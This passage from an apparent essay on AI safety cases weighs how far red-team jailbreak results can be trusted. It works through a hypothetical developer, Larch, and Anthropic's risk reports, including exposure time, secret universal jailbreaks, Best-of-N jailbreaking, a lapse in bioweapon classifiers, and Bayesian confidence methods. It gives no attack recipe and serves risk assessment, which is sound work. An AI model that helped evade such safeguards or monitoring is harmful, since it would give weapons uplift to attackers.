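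This claim needs no estimate of the gap's size because, like a test with the safeguards switched off, it assumes the worst about them and concerns only how soon harm would follow. But it depends on the developer noticing the jailbreak. The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, while the one month begins when the developer identifies the problem, so the developer has two months to discover it. That may not be enough, since the makers of the Flame spyware kept their forgery method secret for at least two years.

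The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to try. According to the paper, the one-month period is an arbitrary stand-in for the time a real developer would need.

### Attackers who are not novices

If the attacker is a state programme or a well-funded criminal group, Larch can't assume that its contractors are more competent than the attacker. Such an attacker could spend far more than $30,000 and keep its jailbreaks secret, so bounties and internet searches might never reveal them. It may also need only a handful of answers and finish within days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats an open question.

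But skilled attackers may gain less from a chatbot. If a group has a 30% chance of success without the chatbot and 33% with it, the uplift is only three percentage points even when the safeguards fail completely. That increase could still matter more than all the novices' attempts if the group's weapon would do much more damage.

Anthropic separated the two kinds of attacker in its February 2026 risk report. For known biological and chemical weapons, where it worried mainly about people with basic technical training, it relied on its safeguards. For novel weapons, where the likely attackers are teams with expert support, it recommended a higher standard, under which even well-resourced groups would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. Anthropic hadn't extended its classifiers to cover every way such teams might use a model, partly because doing so could obstruct useful biology research.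 It rated the risk from novel weapons as low because its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't help these teams substantially. This argument doesn't rely on the safeguards, and it will no longer apply once a model can provide that help.

Anthropic has also tried to build a stronger red team. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) warns that the company may in future face attackers more sophisticated than its current methods can simulate. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined, and in October it reported that an automated system had met that goal. Matching hundreds of bounty hunters is demanding, but a state team might do better still, and the comparison can't reveal attacks that both the system and the bounty hunters missed.

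### Four ways to apply a discount

Suppose Larch will accept at most 0.03 expected successes a year. The measured figure of 0.01 is within that limit, but the kind of discount Larch chooses determines whether the discounted figure is too.

| Discount | Applied to Larch | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost margin | Assume evasion is ten times as fast | 0.08 |
| Expiry date | Trust the measurement for three months | 0.01, rising to 0.03 |
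| Probability of an unknown break | Assume two breaks a year, each open for a month | 0.025 |
| No credit | Assume the safeguards don't work | 0.1 |

A cost margin suits attacks that improve gradually. Larch can base the margin on how much attack success rises with more attempts, better attackers or cheaper computing. The margin gives little protection against a sudden breakthrough like the one that broke SIKE.

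An expiry date deals with attacks that improve after the test. Roodman and Bye estimated that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score fell 13-fold a year. If evasion time fell at the same rate, it would halve in about three months, and Larch would reach its limit. The expiry could also depend on an event, such as the release of a much stronger open model. But an expiry date doesn't help if an attack already works on release day, because the claim is then wrong from the start.

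Assigning a probability to an unknown break allows for both sudden discoveries and attacks that already exist. Larch can base its initial estimate on how often later attacks have broken similar defences, but nobody can count the breaks that remain secret.

Giving the safeguards no credit requires no knowledge of attackers' methods. It is the right choice for a model that would be safe enough without safeguards, but it would rule out releasing any model that depends on them, including Larch's.

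A safety case may need more than one of these. If evasion is twice as fast as measured and there are two breaks a year, Larch's expected figure is 0.042, which is over the limit, although neither problem alone would put it over.

### Time spent exposed

The 0.025 in the table comes from a short calculation. Let f be the fraction of the year during which a break leaves the system exposed. The average risk is

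R = (1 − f) × R_guarded + f × R_unguarded.

Two breaks a year, each open for a month, make f one sixth, so

R = 5/6 × 0.01 + 1/6 × 0.1 = 0.025.

Two thirds of that risk comes from the two exposed months, so Larch gains more from halving its repair time than from halving the risk during guarded periods. Closing each break in half the time reduces f to one twelfth and the total risk to about 0.018. Halving the guarded risk, from 0.01 to 0.005, reduces the total only to about 0.021.

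The month includes the time before anyone notices the break. If Larch takes three weeks to notice a break and one week to fix it, halving the engineering work saves only half a week per break, and the risk stays at about 0.023. A single jailbreak that stays secret can add more risk than several public ones. If one of the two breaks goes unnoticed for six months, the risk rises to about 0.063, more than twice Larch's limit.

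If news coverage of a jailbreak triples the number of attempts while it works, the risk is about 0.058. But the formula can overstate the risk from slow projects. An attacker who needs 20 days of help may find the break only a week before Larch closes it, and would then have to find another way past the safeguards. Anthropic expects would-be makers of biological weapons to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, but says it can't confidently rule out that a detailed plan from a single session would be enough.

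### Anthropic's forecast and its record

Anthropic has published an estimate of f. It expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks of its strongest safeguards to be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". With Larch's invented risk figures, exposure of 10% to 20% would give a total risk between 0.019 and 0.028.

In the February report, Anthropic compared this forecast with experience. It knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak of these safeguards since it introduced upgraded classifiers in May 2025, so exposure from such jailbreaks appears to have been well below the forecast. But Anthropic had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that bounty hunters and outside testers reported privately, so if one had become public, it might have stayed usable for longer than planned.

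The forecast doesn't cover secret jailbreaks, which the report discusses separately. Anthropic thinks an attacker could plausibly find one alone, but that this is less likely than using a public one. Its reasons are that extensive red teaming has found only a limited number of universal jailbreaks, that most of these seem to make the model's answers worse, and that many exploit overlapping weaknesses, so a fix for a known jailbreak may also stop an unknown one. Anthropic thinks a black-market purchase is unlikely because the seller would need customers who all kept the jailbreak from Anthropic, which pays up to $45,000 for a new one.

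Larch could test the point about overlapping weaknesses by setting aside half of its known jailbreaks, building fixes using only the other half, and checking how many of the set-aside jailbreaks still work. If few do, that would be some evidence that the fixes also stop undiscovered jailbreaks of similar kinds.

It's harder to tell whether secret jailbreaks are already in use. Anthropic pays specialists to search the dark web, and they had found no universal jailbreaks in private forums. According to the report, this could mean either that none exist or that the specialists didn't get into the right places. Anthropic had earlier described offline monitoring, the analysis of past conversations, as a possible way to spot jailbreaks in actual use, but it had since given this monitoring less priority because the results weren't useful enough to act on. It therefore relies more on outsiders to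 report jailbreaks.

Exposure can also arise without any attack. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on contractors' conversations with the models. Anthropic published its February report during that period. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the added risk was probably far smaller than if the classifiers had been off for everyone. Still, f was 100% for that group, and no red team looking for jailbreaks would have found the problem. An estimate of exposure should therefore include the developer's mistakes.

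### Conservative Bayesian inference

All these calculations use single best guesses. Engineers who assess safety-critical software can use conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) when they can defend only part of what they believe. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a full prior distribution over the possible failure rates, which the test results then update. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that CBI needs only a few facts about the prior, which the assessor must justify with evidence from before the test.

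Many priors fit those facts. CBI updates each one and reports the worst result. As the assessor adds facts, fewer priors fit, and the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

Suppose that before testing, Larch could justify one belief about X, the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds. It was 75% sure that X was no higher than 1 in 10,000. Its red team then makes 3,000 attempts, and all fail. How sure can Larch now be that X is no higher than 1 in 1,000?

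The worst prior puts the whole 75% at exactly 1 in 10,000, because any lower rate would make the clean test more likely and so help Larch's case. It puts the other 25% just above 1 in 1,000, the rate that best explains a clean test while still breaking the limit. After the test, Larch's confidence is

0.75 × 0.9999^3000 / (0.75 × 0.9999^3000 + 0.25 × 0.999^3000) = 98%.

No prior that fits Larch's belief gives a lower figure, provided that the attempts are independent.

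Red-team attempts often aren't independent, so further failed attacks can lower confidence in a system's robustness. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when the earlier evidence is weak and the tests may be correlated, a conservative assessor must eventually lose confidence as failure-free runs accumulate.

Suppose the 25% now stands for the possibility that all of the attempts are versions of one idea, which had a 5% chance of working. They succeed or fail together, so the chance of a clean test is 95% however many attempts the team makes. If the attempts are independent and X is 1 in 10,000, that chance is 74% for 3,000 attempts but only 5% for 30,000. Larch's confidence in the low rate falls from 75% before the test to 70% after 3,000 failures and 14% after 30,000, because so many failures in a row suggest that the team kept testing the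 same thing. Larch could prevent this drop if it had good reason to believe that X was zero, or if it could show that its attempts were different from one another.

Even with independent attempts, the 98% applies only to attackers who use the same kinds of attack as the red team. Larch's confidence against someone with a different method can rest only on the evidence it had before the test.

### Confidence in the whole argument

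A safety case combines many claims, and doubts about each add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to measure the total doubt with Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 framework. An assessor first checks that the argument is logically sound, then gives each basic claim a probability and combines these into a probability for the main claim.

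Barrett and colleagues tried this on a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, the argument that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. They gave the argument's seven components illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90%.

If the components are independent, the confidence in the conclusion is the product of their probabilities, which was about 17%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts (a 90% probability leaves a 10% doubt) and subtracts the total from 100%. The doubts came to more than 100%, so this method gave zero confidence. To reach 95% confidence by either method, each component would need a probability of about 99.3%, which Barrett and colleagues thought would be extremely difficult.

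Clymer and colleagues' safety case has ten claims that rest directly on evidence or expert judgement. If Larch is 95% sure of each claim and the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is about 60%. Suppose Larch's risk is 0.01 if all ten are true and 0.1 otherwise. The expected risk is then 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.046, well over Larch's limit.

This figure is probably too high, because one false claim needn't make the safeguards useless. The method also gives lower scores to cases that set out more of their assumptions, because each assumption adds a claim. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by hand, but their corrections are subjective.

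Developers can't test for attacks nobody has seen, so a safety case may rely on detecting them after release. But the monitoring could fail too, and Barrett and colleagues note that to estimate that risk, an assessor would need to know what kinds of attack it might miss. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, the ability to limit harm from surprises.

Even rough numbers can show which doubt to resolve first. In the same example, resolving a doubt about how quickly the developer would detect an attack raised overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while instead resolving a doubt about whether managers would take the model offline raised it only to 20%.

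Barrett and colleagues also recommend that outsiders search the safety case for flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Anthropic's governance gives a trust the authority to request an outside review of the August report, but Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust hadn't done so.

### Is any discount arbitrary?

Developers have little official guidance on how large the discount should be. AISI's principles for safeguard evaluation set out five steps but leave developers to decide how much to discount a red-team result. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The reassessment plan works much like an expiry date. AISI also recommends that third parties gather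 or assess some of the evidence, and favours publishing the final justification, with redactions if necessary.

Critics may object that this freedom makes any discount arbitrary. Larch's chatbot passes with two month-long breaks a year but fails with a tenfold cost margin, so a company eager to release it could choose the first discount. The resulting figure would look scientific but add nothing to the evidence.

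Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a more basic criticism of AI safety cases in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They say these cases present a system as safe because its developer can't find problems with it at deployment. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced the risk at every stage of its design, and test flights without a crash are only part of the argument. By this reasoning, failed attacks aren't enough for a good safety case, however heavily they are discounted, and the developer also needs evidence from earlier stages, such as steps taken in training to limit what the model knows about weapons. Feakins and colleagues also oppose turning safety-case arguments into rigid standards, a position that would count against using a single discount for every system.

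The criticism is a good reason to gather other evidence, but a developer that relies on safeguards still has to decide how much to trust them. Using no discount means assuming that the red team found the best possible attack. Later attacks have disproved that assumption for most published defences that researchers re-examined, so a rough discount is easier to justify than none.

Instead of choosing a discount, Larch can also report how large an error its conclusion could survive. If its evasion times are right, its risk stays within the limit as long as breaks leave it exposed for less than 22% of the year, or about 2.7 months. If there are no breaks, its risk stays within the limit as long as the evasion times are overestimated by no more than a factor of two. Reviewers then only need to judge whether a larger error, or a combination of smaller errors that pushes the risk over the limit,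 is plausible. It is quite plausible that the evasion times are off by more than a factor of two, since adding one technique to Best-of-N jailbreaking cut the number of attempts it needed by a factor of 22. Larch therefore shouldn't release its chatbot on this evidence.

Developers can also check some discounts against later events. Anthropic published its forecast of one day in five to ten, then reported what happened. If developers routinely forecast and reported the number of breaks and the time taken to notice and repair each one, they could replace their first guesses with measured rates.

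Larch can also overcorrect. If it makes five separate assumptions that each double the estimated risk, the estimate rises 32-fold, perhaps without anyone intending that. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations may end up "crying wolf" and burden developers needlessly. Larch should record what each allowance is for, so it doesn't count the same unknown attack several times.

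The objection is hardest to answer for breaks that stay secret, because no one will know how many there were, and it matters most where the possible harm is greatest. Barrett and colleagues report Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to use probabilities of this kind mainly for less critical systems. For a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, Larch would do better to rely on improvements that help regardless of the true rate of secret breaks. For example, halving the time that every break stays open halves the risk those breaks add, whether there are two a year or ten.
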